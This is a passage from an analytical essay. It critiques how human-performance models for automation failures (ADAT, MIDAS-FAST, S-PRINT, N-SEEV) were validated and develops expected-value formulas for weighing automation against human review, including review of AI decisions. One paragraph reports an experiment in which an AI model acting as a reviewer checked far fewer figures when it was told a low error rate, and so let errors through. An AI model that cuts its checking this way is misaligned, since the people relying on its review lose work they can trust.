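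The designer recreates the cockpit layout in ADAT and describes how pilots interact with the system. ADAT then checks six aspects of the design: the layout of displays and controls, how noticeable changes are, whether terms are meaningful, whether terms and symbols are easy to confuse, how complex the modes are, and the procedures pilots follow. Each check produces a traffic-light rating. If ADAT finds a problem, it links to summaries of research that explain the problem or suggest solutions.

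The check on noticing changes relies heavily on N-SEEV. It accounts for how salient and expected a mode change is, where the code appears, and how busy the pilot is likely to be in that phase of flight. It also accounts for elapsed time, because research on change blindness suggests that people who do not notice a change within five to ten seconds will probably miss it. A design gets a worse rating if an important code appears inconspicuously at the edge of the pilot's view during a busy descent.

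The complexity check concerns what happens after the pilot has seen the code. It covers how many modes there are, how they affect one another, whether the pilot or the automation triggers each change, and how the system shows what a change will do to the flight path. A pilot who sees only a code, rather than a drawing of the path, has to remember what that mode does. Sebok and Wickens expect a more complex system to reduce situation awareness and so make pilots worse at dealing with surprises.

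A designer can use these ratings to decide where to look for problems, but not to calculate expected value, because a red light for noticing doesn't give a miss rate or a delay in seconds. ADAT also examines only the problems that a feature might cause. If an extra mode saved fuel on every flight, the ratings would reflect the added complexity but not the fuel savings. Sebok and Wickens concluded from the three projects that simulating performance over a whole mission gives far more insight than a simple design assessment.

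### Which parts of the trade-off the tools cover

MIDAS-FAST and S-PRINT predict most of the human performance involved in the trade-off. Neither estimates how often the automation will fail or how much harm a failure will do, so an analyst needs other sources for both before using the predictions to calculate the trade-off.

| Part of the trade-off | ADAT | MIDAS-FAST | S-PRINT |
|---|---|---|---|
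| Failure probability | Not covered | The user enters reliability | The user enters reliability, which also affects the penalty |
| Failure cost | Not covered | Predicts collisions but puts no price on them | Predicts lost time but puts no price on it |
| Workload | Assumed from the phase of flight | Predicted | Predicted |
| Situation awareness | Rated indirectly, through mode complexity and feedback | Predicted | Included only through the penalty |
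| Recovery | Rates how noticeable changes are, but not how well pilots correct problems | Predicts whether the operator notices the failure and avoids a collision | Predicts the time to detect and repair a fault |

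## Did the tools' predictions match what people did?

Sebok and Wickens report that all three tools passed their tests. ADAT ranked three flight management systems in the expected order. For MIDAS-FAST and S-PRINT, the developers compared predictions with the behaviour of people doing the same tasks and found correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. An earlier test of N-SEEV, which all three tools use, found a correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means the predicted and observed values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

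The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because each one compares averages for a handful of conditions:

| Prediction | Averages compared | Correlation | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed failures with the robotic arm (MIDAS-FAST) | 3 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Time to detect a fault (S-PRINT) | 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Time to repair a fault (S-PRINT) | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Missed events in the cockpit (N-SEEV) | 6 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

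The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the predictions were unrelated to the results. It can be calculated from the other two columns if the averages are independent. Only the detection time meets the usual standard of 0.05. The developers expected positive correlations, which would justify halving the p-values, but the arm (0.08) and the repair time (0.06) would still fall short.

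### Three designs in the expected order

In the test of ADAT, which involved no flying and no failures, five experts used the tool to rate three flight management systems. Four of the experts had training in human factors, and four had flown aircraft, two as commercial pilots. They gave the lowest ratings to a commercial system with known problems. A newer system, developed to fix earlier problems, came second. The highest ratings went to a design by human factors specialists who wanted to make the automation less complex.

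Three designs can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would produce this order one time in six. The top-rated design also came from specialists trying to solve much the same problems that ADAT looks for. Their agreement with ADAT therefore mainly shows that the tool reflects expert opinion, although disagreement would have been worrying. Nobody measured whether pilots notice more mode changes with the top-rated system.

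### The robotic arm

The test of MIDAS-FAST used the robotic-arm experiment by Li and colleagues. The 36 participants practised for several hours with automation that always worked, and then did six trials with correct coordinates. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and the hazard warning failed.

On that last trial, the researchers recorded how often the arm hit the table or entered a no-fly zone. According to Wickens, the guidance line's failure hurt performance only minimally compared with flying by hand. The autopilot's failure hurt it much more.

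Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2015) compare these results with those of the simulated operator in *Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency*. The correlation of 0.97 is based on three points, one each for manual control, the guidance line and the autopilot.

The lumberjack effect already predicted the order of the three, and once the order is right, the correlation must be at least 0.5 and is likely to be high. If someone drew three predicted and three observed values at random from a bell curve and sorted each set from lowest to highest, the correlation between the two sets would be at least 0.97 about 41% of the time.

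The model probably did better than that, though. If manual control and the guidance line had the same failure rate, a model that spaced the three conditions evenly would score only 0.87. The model scored higher, so it probably also put the big jump in the right place, between the guidance line and the autopilot. A designer choosing between those two would want to know about that jump.

The observed rates are uncertain. Each person can experience a first failure only once, so 36 participants can provide at most 36 first failures. If 12 people experienced one in each condition, and six of the 12 in one condition hit something, the true rate for that condition could be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

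### Repairs without the aid

S-PRINT's developers tested it on a more demanding job. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues describe the experiment, in which 54 students operated the robotic arm while looking after a simulated life-support system. Some steered the arm along a guidance line, and the others supervised an autopilot.

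The students practised for two hours and came back on another day for seven trials. In each trial, the life-support system developed a fault, such as a leak or a stuck valve. In the first six, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and explained how to repair it. In the seventh, the aid still indicated a fault but gave no diagnosis or advice. Nobody had told the students that this could happen.

The four conditions are the two ways of operating the arm, each with and without advice. S-PRINT's predictions correlated 0.99 with the average time to detect the fault and 0.88 with the average time to repair it.

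Any sensible model would predict that repairs take longer without advice, and that difference alone could produce a high correlation. Suppose students steering by hand took 70 seconds to make a repair with advice and 160 without it, while the other students took 60 and 150. A model that predicted 60 and 150 for the students steering by hand, and 70 and 160 for the others, would get the effect of steering by hand backwards in both conditions. Its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the observed times.

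The experiment also tested only an obvious kind of failure. The students could see that the life-support system had a fault, and they could hardly overlook the missing advice. The 0.99 for detection time is therefore not evidence that S-PRINT correctly predicts how long people take to notice a wrong diagnosis or a failure without an alert.

### Correlation and calibration

Calibration is agreement between the predicted and observed values themselves. A model can have a very high correlation and poor calibration, as these invented miss rates for the arm show:

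| | Manual | Guidance line | Autopilot | Correlation with observed rates | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 20% | 25% | 60% | | |
| Model A | 10% | 12.5% | 30% | 1.00 | 30 points |
| Model B | 25% | 20% | 55% | 0.97 | 5 points |

Model A's predictions correlate perfectly with the results, but it predicts only half the misses. Model B ranks manual control and the guidance line in the wrong order but is much better at estimating how bad failures will be. A designer who only wants to know which of the three options has the worst failures could use either model.

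MIDAS-FAST seems to have erred in the same direction as Model A. In a backup slide for a 2021 talk, Wickens plotted the observed rate of collisions and near misses against the model's predictions and noted that people did worse than predicted. His explanation was "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not," apparently meaning that people looked without taking in what they saw.

Yet according to the main slides of the same talk, the model accurately predicts the *amount* of the failure cost that comes from poor monitoring. Both statements can be true if part of the cost has causes that N-SEEV leaves out, such as operators looking at the right display without taking it in, or seeing that the arm is off course but stopping it too late.

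On this reading, the predicted miss rate is a minimum. A designer who used it in an expected-value calculation would underestimate the expected loss from failures, probably most of all for the autopilot. Multiplying the prediction by a correction factor would fix this if the shortfall were always the same, but one experiment with one arm can't establish that.

### Surprised pilots

The earlier test of N-SEEV gives better evidence on calibration, because it reports how far the predicted miss rates were from the observed ones. Wickens and colleagues took the observed rates from their meta-analysis of unexpected events in flight simulators. They chose three contrasts, one of which concerned a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that shows the route as a path for the pilot to follow. The predicted differences below follow from the slopes that they report:

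| Contrast | Observed miss rates | Observed difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events outside the window: complete surprise, or after an earlier event | 50% and 23% | 27 points | 10 points |
| Events after an earlier one: inside the cockpit, or outside | 41% and 23% | 18 points | 11 points |
| Complete surprises outside the window: with the highway display, or without it | 55% and 33% | 22 points | 23 points |

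All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within seven. The line fitted in the paper's graph implies that the predictions averaged about 36%, against 38% for the observations. The text gives the line a different intercept, which would make the average prediction 13 points too low, but the reported errors are too small for that to be right. So the model was fairly well calibrated overall, and considerably more informative than a correlation of 0.73 suggests.

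But the model's largest error was on black swans. Complete surprise raised the observed miss rate by 27 points, and the model predicted a rise of only 10. The researchers offer two explanations. One is that more of the complete-surprise studies used the highway display. The other is that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. The model treats the step from a small expectancy to none as an ordinary reduction. But people may respond very differently to an event they consider unlikely and one that has never crossed their minds. If the second explanation is right, the tools will underestimate misses in the situation they were built for.

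The six averages also overlap. Two of the contrasts include the same condition, events outside the window that followed an earlier event, so there are only five distinct conditions. The p-value for five independent averages would be about 0.16. These five are not fully independent either, because the studies in the third contrast also contribute to the 50% figure in the first.

The researchers had meant to include real accidents, but in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots eventually detected the event, so they couldn't extract a miss rate. In these studies, "missed" may only mean that the pilot hadn't noticed the event by the time the researchers stopped counting. A cost estimate should depend on whether the pilot notices in time to act, and the time available varies from one emergency to another.

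### Were the predictions made in advance?

If developers adjust a model after seeing the results, a close match shows only that the model can be made to fit. N-SEEV's developers, for example, chose the rate of two looks a second and the 7.5-second cutoff to fit an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter on how well people notice changes in a simulated cockpit display. With those settings, the correlations for that experiment were above 0.95, but the correlation for the meta-analysis was 0.73.

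Some of that drop must be due to the greater variety of studies in the meta-analysis. But even the test that produced the 0.73 was not fully independent, because the 7.5-second cutoff was also the one that gave the best correlation with the meta-analysis. The researchers also had to choose the model's inputs for each condition. For flights with the highway display, they gave the main flight instrument the maximum value and expectancy, 1.0 for each, and for flights without it they used 0.3 and 0.4. Other plausible numbers would have produced different miss rates.

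In S-PRINT, the developers changed one component after seeing the data. It predicts which task an overloaded person will attend to, and it originally scored each task's attractiveness like this:

Attractiveness = priority + interest + salience − difficulty

In the life-support experiment, the students spent more time on the harder task, and their ratings of priority did not help to predict what they attended to. Wickens and colleagues therefore dropped priority and changed the sign of difficulty:

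Attractiveness = interest + salience + difficulty

The new formula correlated 0.98 with the share of time that students spent looking at the life-support display in eight conditions. The researchers had reasons for both changes. An earlier experiment had also found that priority mattered little, and a meta-analysis had found that people tend to stay with a difficult task once they have started it. But the researchers chose the formula after seeing the results. Four attributes that can each be added, subtracted or left out allow 80 formulas, and some would probably fit eight averages well by luck.

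The researchers also lacked some of the ratings that the formula needed. Only 11 students rated the interest and salience of the life-support task separately for monitoring and for repairs, so the researchers assumed that the others would have answered similarly. They did not ask how difficult repairs were without the aid, so they estimated this from another experiment.

Sebok and Wickens do not say whether the correlations of 0.99 and 0.88 date from before or after any improvements to the model, so it is unclear how far such adjustments affected them. Sebok and colleagues describe the validation study as an opportunity to improve the model and make its predictions more accurate. Sebok (2015), in *Predicting Human Performance in Unexpected Events*, also lists both model development and validation as purposes of the project's experiments.

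Even if the predictions were made before the test, they were for a life-support simulation the team had already used. Gore's *Using Empirical Research and Human Performance Modeling to Predict Astronaut Performance* describes an earlier experiment that the team ran with the same simulation to help build its model of how people respond to automation failures. A good prediction for that simulation does not show that S-PRINT would work as well for, say, a power plant.

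For the robotic arm, Sebok and colleagues say they used targeted experiments to build the model and validation studies to check it, but they don't say whether they kept the two sets of data apart.

The teams that built the tools also ran these tests. Li and Nadine Sarter, who carried out the arm experiment with Wickens and Sebok, belonged to the MIDAS-FAST project. This is common for research software and is no reason to distrust the data, but outsiders would be more likely to try designs and failures that the developers had not thought of. Outside these teams, a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Visual attention in human-machine interaction*, discusses SEEV, the scanning model on which N-SEEV is built, while examining whether measures of visual attention predict how well people perform. Such work can show whether SEEV correctly predicts where people look, but S-PRINT's repair times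 and MIDAS-FAST's miss rates would need separate tests.

### What a better test would take

In 2011, Sebok and colleagues promised only a "partially-validated tool" for the robotic arm. Sebok and Wickens later argued that fully validating such models is virtually impossible, because the models predict many aspects of performance and their results vary from run to run. No experiment with people could cover all of this, so they recommended designing experiments around the outputs that matter most to users.

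Some outputs are also hard to compare with measurements. A model can predict workload and situation awareness continuously during a mission, but experiments usually measure them by interrupting people with questions or asking for ratings afterwards. Sebok and Wickens suggest averaging the model's predictions over the scenario or using continuous physiological measures of workload. They also accept comparisons with other people's published experiments if the scenarios are similar enough.

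This is a reasonable position, and it makes the choice of outputs important, because weighing automation's routine benefits against its failures requires knowing how often people fail to correct a first failure in time. If that rate is near 50%, estimating it to within ten percentage points either way takes about 96 first failures, and each participant can supply only one. Comparing manual control, the guidance line and the autopilot would therefore take nearly 290 people, each with hours of practice beforehand. Even that experiment might give the wrong rate for astronauts, who receive hundreds of hours of training on the real arm.

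Other improvements would take little effort. The developers could publish their predictions before running the experiment, and report the errors in seconds or percentage points alongside the correlation. They could also test a design that the model predicts will break the usual pattern, such as an autopilot with the clearance view moved next to the main display. If people recovered as well with that autopilot as they do by hand, the result would support N-SEEV in particular, because the lumberjack effect alone would predict worse recovery with the autopilot.

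## How can the parts be combined to say when more automation pays?

A designer who has a prediction of recovery can combine it with the routine gain, the failure rate and the cost of a failure. The expected-value rule does this in one sum:

Net value per use = routine gain − (probability of failure × chance of no recovery × cost of an unrecovered failure)

This version is a simple illustration with invented figures, not a published or tested model. All values have to be in the same unit, such as minutes of crew time.

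The routine gain is the improvement over doing the job by hand, including any reduction in workload. The value of that reduction depends on what people do with the freed time. If an autopilot for a robotic arm frees ten minutes of an astronaut's time, the gain is ten minutes of work if the astronaut spends them servicing the life-support system, but there is little gain if the astronaut has to spend them watching the arm.

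Situation awareness has no separate term because the chance of no recovery already includes its effect. An operator who has lost track of the arm does no damage until something fails, but is then less likely to recover from the failure. A separate penalty for poor awareness would count that harm twice.

The chance of no recovery also includes failures that people notice but misdiagnose or correct too late. In the N-SEEV illustration, the operator on autopilot missed 21% of failures. Suppose operators correctly diagnose 80% of the failures they notice, and correct 80% of those in time. They recover from 0.79 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of failures, so the chance of no recovery is 49%. A designer who used the 21% miss rate instead would underestimate the expected loss by more than half.

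### An aid against full automation

Suppose a diagnostic aid gains 4 units per use and full automation gains 10. Each fails once in 1,000 uses, and an unrecovered failure costs 10,000 units. People fail to recover from 20% of failures with the aid and 60% with full automation. The net values are:

- Diagnostic aid: 4 − (0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000) = 2
- Full automation: 10 − (0.001 × 0.6 × 10,000) = 4

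Full automation is the better choice, although its failures cost three times as much per use. (The sums credit the routine gain even on the one use in 1,000 that fails, which changes the results by 0.01 at most.) A higher cost of failure reverses the choice:

| Cost of an unrecovered failure | Net value of the aid | Net value of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 |
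| 15,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 18,000 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 25,000 | −1 | −5 |

If working by hand avoided these failures, both designs would be worse than working by hand once the cost passed 20,000. But operators working by hand can also get the robotic arm's coordinates wrong. If they failed to recover from 10% of these errors, the aid would still be worth having up to a cost of 40,000.

### The break-even point

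Two designs that fail equally often have the same net value when:

probability of failure × cost = difference in routine gain ÷ difference in unrecovered share

In the example, the right side is 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15. The designs tie if a failure happens once in 1,000 uses and costs 15,000, or once in 100,000 uses and costs 1.5 million. Full automation is better when the probability of a failure times its cost is below 15, and the aid is better above that.

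The formula also gives the value of better recovery. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a cost of 10,000, cutting the unrecovered share by ten percentage points saves an average of one unit per use. A display that lowered the share for full automation from 60% to 50% would therefore be worth installing if it cost less than one unit per use. If a display lowered the share to 20%, full automation would be better at any cost of failure.

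Full automation may also fail more often than the aid, because it has to choose and carry out an action as well as diagnose. Each unrecovered share then has to be multiplied by its own failure rate before the two are compared. At a cost of 10,000, full automation would lose its advantage if it failed once in 750 uses while the aid still failed once in 1,000.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses almost the same formula to judge whether AI assistance saves time. The break-even time for handling a defect is the time saved per task divided by the extra defects per task in the finished work. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks saves time overall only if each defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo's version needs no separate estimates of failure and recovery, because it uses an audit of the finished work to count the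 defects that got past both the tool and the person. It therefore suits a tool already in use, but it cannot predict how a new display or a different degree of automation would affect those defects.

### When the recovery estimate is wrong

If people actually fail to recover from 80% of failures under full automation, rather than 60%, its net value at a cost of 10,000 falls from 4 to 2, the same as the aid's. This 20-point correction lowers the break-even cost by a third.

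An error of that size would be easy to make. If the 60% came from an experiment in which nine of 15 people failed to recover, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%, and the net value anywhere from 6.8 to 1.6. MIDAS-FAST's predictions also seem to have been too optimistic.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. If the aid's unrecovered share is 20%, full automation is the better choice under these conditions:

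| Probability of failure × cost | Full automation is better if its unrecovered share is |
|---|---|
| 5 | Anything at all |
| 10 | Below 80% |
| 15 | Below 60% |
| 30 | Below 40% |
| 100 | Below 26% |
| 1,000 | Below 20.6% |

When the product is under 7.5, full automation would be better even if nobody ever recovered from its failures, so the designer doesn't need to estimate its recovery rate. This is probably true of a photocopier. At the other end of the table, full automation has to be almost as recoverable as the aid to be the better choice, and no affordable experiment could measure a difference of 0.6 percentage points. At stakes that high, a designer would do better to look for a design that makes failures easy to catch than to refine the estimate.

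### A formula for AI systems

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar calculation for AI that makes decisions or takes actions:

Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and automation level) × expected severity

Their middle term corresponds to the probability of no recovery. They show that it equals the probability that a person or system acts on a failed output, if doing so always causes harm. An organisation can measure that probability if it logs the failures that people catch as well as those that get through. Srivastava and Sah note that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses, while AI in healthcare and content moderation has nothing as standardised.

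The automation level, A, runs from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three scores: who makes the decision (0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves, 1 if the system decides), how hard the system is to override, and how slowly its failures come to light. The total cost per decision is:

TC(A) = C_auto(A) + C_oversight(A) + P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure, H is harm and S is its severity. The direct cost of the process and the cost of human oversight both fall as A rises, while the expected loss grows. At the best level, a small increase in A would save exactly as much as it added to the expected loss:

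dC_auto/dA + dC_oversight/dA + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

As an invented example, suppose the first two costs add up to 10(1 − A)² and the probability of harm after a failure is 0.1 + 0.8A². If the failure probability times the severity is 10, the condition becomes −20(1 − A) + 16A = 0, and the best level of automation is about 0.56. Doubling the severity lowers it to about 0.38.

The condition is sure to identify the lowest-cost level only if the curves have the right shape. Srivastava and Sah assume that all three are convex, so each further step of automation saves no more than the last and adds at least as much risk. The assumption about risk is doubtful, because a probability that climbs steeply has to level off as it approaches 100%. In one of the earlier patterns for the robotic arm, the unrecovered share went from 10% to 60% to 70%, and the medium degree of automation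 was the worst of the three. With a smooth curve of that shape, the condition could identify the highest-cost level instead. Srivastava and Sah also list logistic and threshold curves as possibilities, and neither is convex throughout.

The scale is also a problem, because a derivative with respect to A requires more than a ranking of degrees of automation, which is all researchers have. Using the highest of the three scores gives odd results too, because any system that decides for itself scores 1, even if a kill switch lets a person stop it quickly.

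### The credit example

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to a lender that uses AI to process 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and harm costs $50,000 on average, including fines, legal costs and damage to reputation. They compare a fully automated process with one in which people review every approval above $10,000:

- Fully automated: 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision
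- With human review: 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225 per decision

Review therefore prevents $1.05 million of losses a month. If it costs $100,000, the lender is $950,000 better off.

The 15% in the second line comes from an assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures. The paper gives no evidence for this figure, but review would still pay if the true figure were far lower. Review costs $100 per decision, and the failure probability times the severity is $1,500, so by the break-even formula review has to reduce the share of failures that get through by 6.7 percentage points. The automated process already stops 15% of failures, so review pays if it raises that share to about 22%.

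The result depends more on the $50,000 figure for average harm. If the average harm were $5,000, reviewers would have to catch about 82% of failures for review to save money. If they caught 57% instead, the rate of correct repairs in the life-support experiment when the aid was wrong, review and losses together would cost the lender about $165 per decision, compared with $128 in losses under full automation.

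Even the 85% seems inconsistent with the set-up. The reviewers see only approvals above $10,000, but the 85% is applied to all failures, including those on smaller loans and wrongly rejected applications. The calculation also leaves out any harm the reviewers do, because the formula only includes harm that follows an AI failure. If reviewers wrongly reversed 1% of the 970 good decisions, at $5,000 each, the lender would lose another $48,500 a month.

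The formula also assumes that the probability of failure is the same at every automation level. Srivastava and Sah suggest this could be wrong because developers might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or because the system might handle more cases and so encounter more unusual ones. If better testing cut the failure rate of the automated process to 2%, its expected loss would be $850 per decision instead of $1,275. That would not change the choice here, but it could if the two designs were closer.

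Srivastava and Sah also conclude that organisations tend to spend too much on making models accurate and too little on oversight, especially where automation is high, but their formula does not establish this. In the automated process, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point saves $425 per decision, while lowering the share of failures that get through by one percentage point saves $15. The first improvement is probably much harder to achieve, since it requires eliminating a third of all failures. The better investment depends on what each improvement costs, and the paper has no data on that.

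### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put new software into service with a configuration error that reactivated old code. It lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped the system. Srivastava and Sah enter this into their formula as:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

They estimate that Knight could have lost at most $500 million. They conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98 each time the firm deployed software.

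This confuses the loss from one bad deployment with the expected loss, which is an average over all deployments, including those that went well. A firm whose deployments failed 98% of the time would probably have gone out of business before 2012. A single accident is very little evidence of how often deployments fail. If one in 1,000 failed, the same formula would give an expected loss of $450,000, and the 2012 disaster could still have happened.

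The 0.9 is also a problem, because it is Knight's automation score and the formula needs a probability of harm. The paper has no consistent way to convert one into the other. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of harm for Knight but 85% for the lender, and scores of 0.3 and 0.1 both correspond to 15%. The scores also do not follow the paper's own definition, under which a fully autonomous system scores 1 and one that needs human approval scores at least 0.5.

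These errors affect the paper's estimate of the value of oversight. The estimate assumes that better controls would have reduced the chance of harm from 90% to 15%, and so cut the expected loss to $74 million. That is a saving of 83% whatever the failure rate, but the amount of money saved depends on that rate. If one deployment in 1,000 fails, the controls save $375,000 per deployment instead of about $367 million. Srivastava and Sah suggest that such controls might cost $1 million to $5 million a year. Knight would then have needed between three and 14 deployments a year for the controls to pay for themselves, which is plausible but not obvious.

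One proposed control is a switch that halts trading within five minutes. If Knight's losses built up evenly, it would still have lost about $49 million in that time. The switch would reduce the harm without preventing it, so a single probability of harm describes its effect poorly. In cases like this, it makes more sense to multiply the probability of failure by the average cost of the delay before someone intervenes.

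N-SEEV predicts this kind of delay. In the earlier illustration, the average delay was two seconds by hand and five on autopilot. If damage grows steadily, a failure on autopilot does 2.5 times as much harm. If all the damage comes at once after 7.5 seconds, when the arm hits the table, the expected harm is about 15 times greater on autopilot, because the operator is about 15 times more likely to miss the deadline. So the designer has to know how damage builds up before choosing which prediction to use.

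Srivastava and Sah do not measure how the probability of harm changes with the automation level. For later work, they propose collecting data on more than 500 incidents from several industries, along with the number of deployments that had no incident. MIDAS-FAST and S-PRINT are meant to predict the same relationship for one design at a time, before it is built. Their predictions would not transfer directly to the lender, because they concern people who watch displays while doing other tasks, and a loan officer reading an application may miss errors for different reasons.

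### Weaker reviewers can mean less review or more

Several other recent models put a price on human review of AI. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers software that reads figures from documents. Let q be the probability that a figure is correct, c the cost of reviewing it, L the loss from an error and r the probability that the figure is still wrong after review. Review has the lower expected loss when:

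q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs $1, an error costs $50 and 2% of figures are still wrong after review, reviewing a figure saves money on average when its chance of being correct is below 96%. If 10% are still wrong, the threshold falls to 88%, so less effective reviewers should review fewer figures.

A model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) leads to the same conclusion for AI agents. It defines autonomy, a, as the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews. Unlike the automation score, this share is a true numerical scale. With c as the cost of reviewing one action and h as the harm expected from an unreviewed one, the expected cost per action is:

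T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The β represents the way errors spread through later actions that nobody reviews either. If errors do not spread, it is best to review either everything or nothing, depending on whether h is larger than c. If they do spread, a share in between can be best:

a* = (c − h) ÷ 2βh

For instance, when h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78%. The model is conceptual and assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm. If reviewers let through half of the harm, the best share would rise to about 94%.

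An organisation that minimises expected cost will send fewer cases to human reviewers if they are less reliable, but one that has to meet a fixed standard of reliability must send more. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates policies for deciding which of an agent's cases should go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent for review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies sent every case to a person, which in effect meant not deploying the agent. When there is a reliability target, a ten-point error in estimating reviewers' success rate can therefore determine whether automation is worth having.

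### Recovery changes as the automation improves

These models treat the success of review as a fixed number. In practice, people decide how hard to check, and they have less reason to do so when errors are rare. Lijo works out how much checking is best for someone who knows the AI's error rate. In the main example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and ten minutes to repair it. An error that gets through costs 600 minutes. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5), so each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before. Minimising the total expected time gives these results:

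| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 | 85% |
| 0.5% | None | 5 | 100% |

Between the first row and the third, the AI becomes ten times more reliable, but the finished work does not improve because people use the whole improvement to save time. A model that kept the share of missed errors at 8.5% would predict that 1.7 errors per 1,000 drafts get through when the AI's error rate falls to 2%, which is too low by a factor of five. Lijo also shows that the result is only approximate if people stop checking as soon as they find an error, and that it can fail if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve.

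People who trust the AI too much do worse, even though nobody in this example is careless. If they believe it errs one-tenth as often as it really does, they can save about 12 minutes of their own time per draft but add 33.5 minutes to the total time. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, whereas the theory predicts a gradual adjustment. The experiment does not show how people would behave.

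*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a similar jump. Workers choose whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. A small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from delegating and checking to delegating without checking. The chance of no recovery then rises suddenly, so the smooth curve that Srivastava and Sah's condition requires does not exist.

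Huang and colleagues also let the worker and the employer have different stakes. Suppose the organisation loses 600 minutes to each error in Lijo's example, but the person checking bears only 60 of them. That person then has no reason to check, even when 10% of drafts contain an error, so 100 errors per 1,000 drafts get through instead of 8.5.

An employer could pay people to check the AI's output, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. If a check takes a dollar's worth of effort and catches any error, a reviewer needs a bonus of at least $100 per error found when one output in 100 is wrong, and $1,000 when one in 1,000 is. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that an organisation may sensibly choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, or do without oversight and accept occasional failures.

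Skill changes more slowly than effort. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that can let an AI do the work or keep a less capable worker involved. Involving the worker lowers output today but preserves skill for the times when the AI fails. The involvement needed to stop that skill from declining is:

γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate at which it builds up. With the values from Singh and colleagues' main illustration (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the worker needs 57% of full involvement if the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails 1% of the time, the worker needs 98%, which removes much of the point of automating. The model assumes that everybody knows when the AI has failed, so it covers taking over from a system that has stopped but not detecting errors that nobody has noticed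 yet.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate what this can do to recovery. Their simulated organisation pays for people to practise finding errors, and also has an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable. It chooses the amount of practice that minimises its expected costs, including all the harm from errors:

| Automated checker | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first becomes unavailable |
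|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

This is the lumberjack effect without complacency, since the organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it. That choice is right by the organisation's own criterion, because the best checker lowers its expected cost by more than half when the comparison starts from the same level of skill. Requiring it to keep enough skill to detect at least 50% of errors during any interruption would add about 15% to its cost with the best checker, and nothing with the other two. The figures come from chosen parameters, not a real workplace, but they show why a designer should not assume that recovery measured with one checker will stay the same with a better one.

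### Measuring people's responses first

Most of these models have never predicted the behaviour of real people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is an exception. The researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. They calculated how often people were right at each level of the AI's confidence, and used those rates to predict the accuracy of several ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, including some that nobody had tried. They then tested the predictions on a new group of people.

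All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best policy let the AI decide when it estimated the probability that a statement was true at below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people who could see its estimate. This was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people with the AI's estimate made every decision. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI was completely unsure. The method did not need to explain this difference, because the measured accuracy already included its effect. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated that with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of work would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

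Their main analysis counts every wrong answer equally, which would be a mistake where one kind of error costs much more than another. Suppose the AI considers each of 1,000 statements 95% likely to be true. If the AI decides, it accepts all of them, including about 50 that are false. Suppose people would catch 30 of the false statements but wrongly reject 150 true ones. They would be right 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the AI. But if accepting a false statement costs 100 units and rejecting a true one costs one, the AI's errors cost 5,000 units and the people's cost 2,150.

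## Why can good average performance hide the largest cost?

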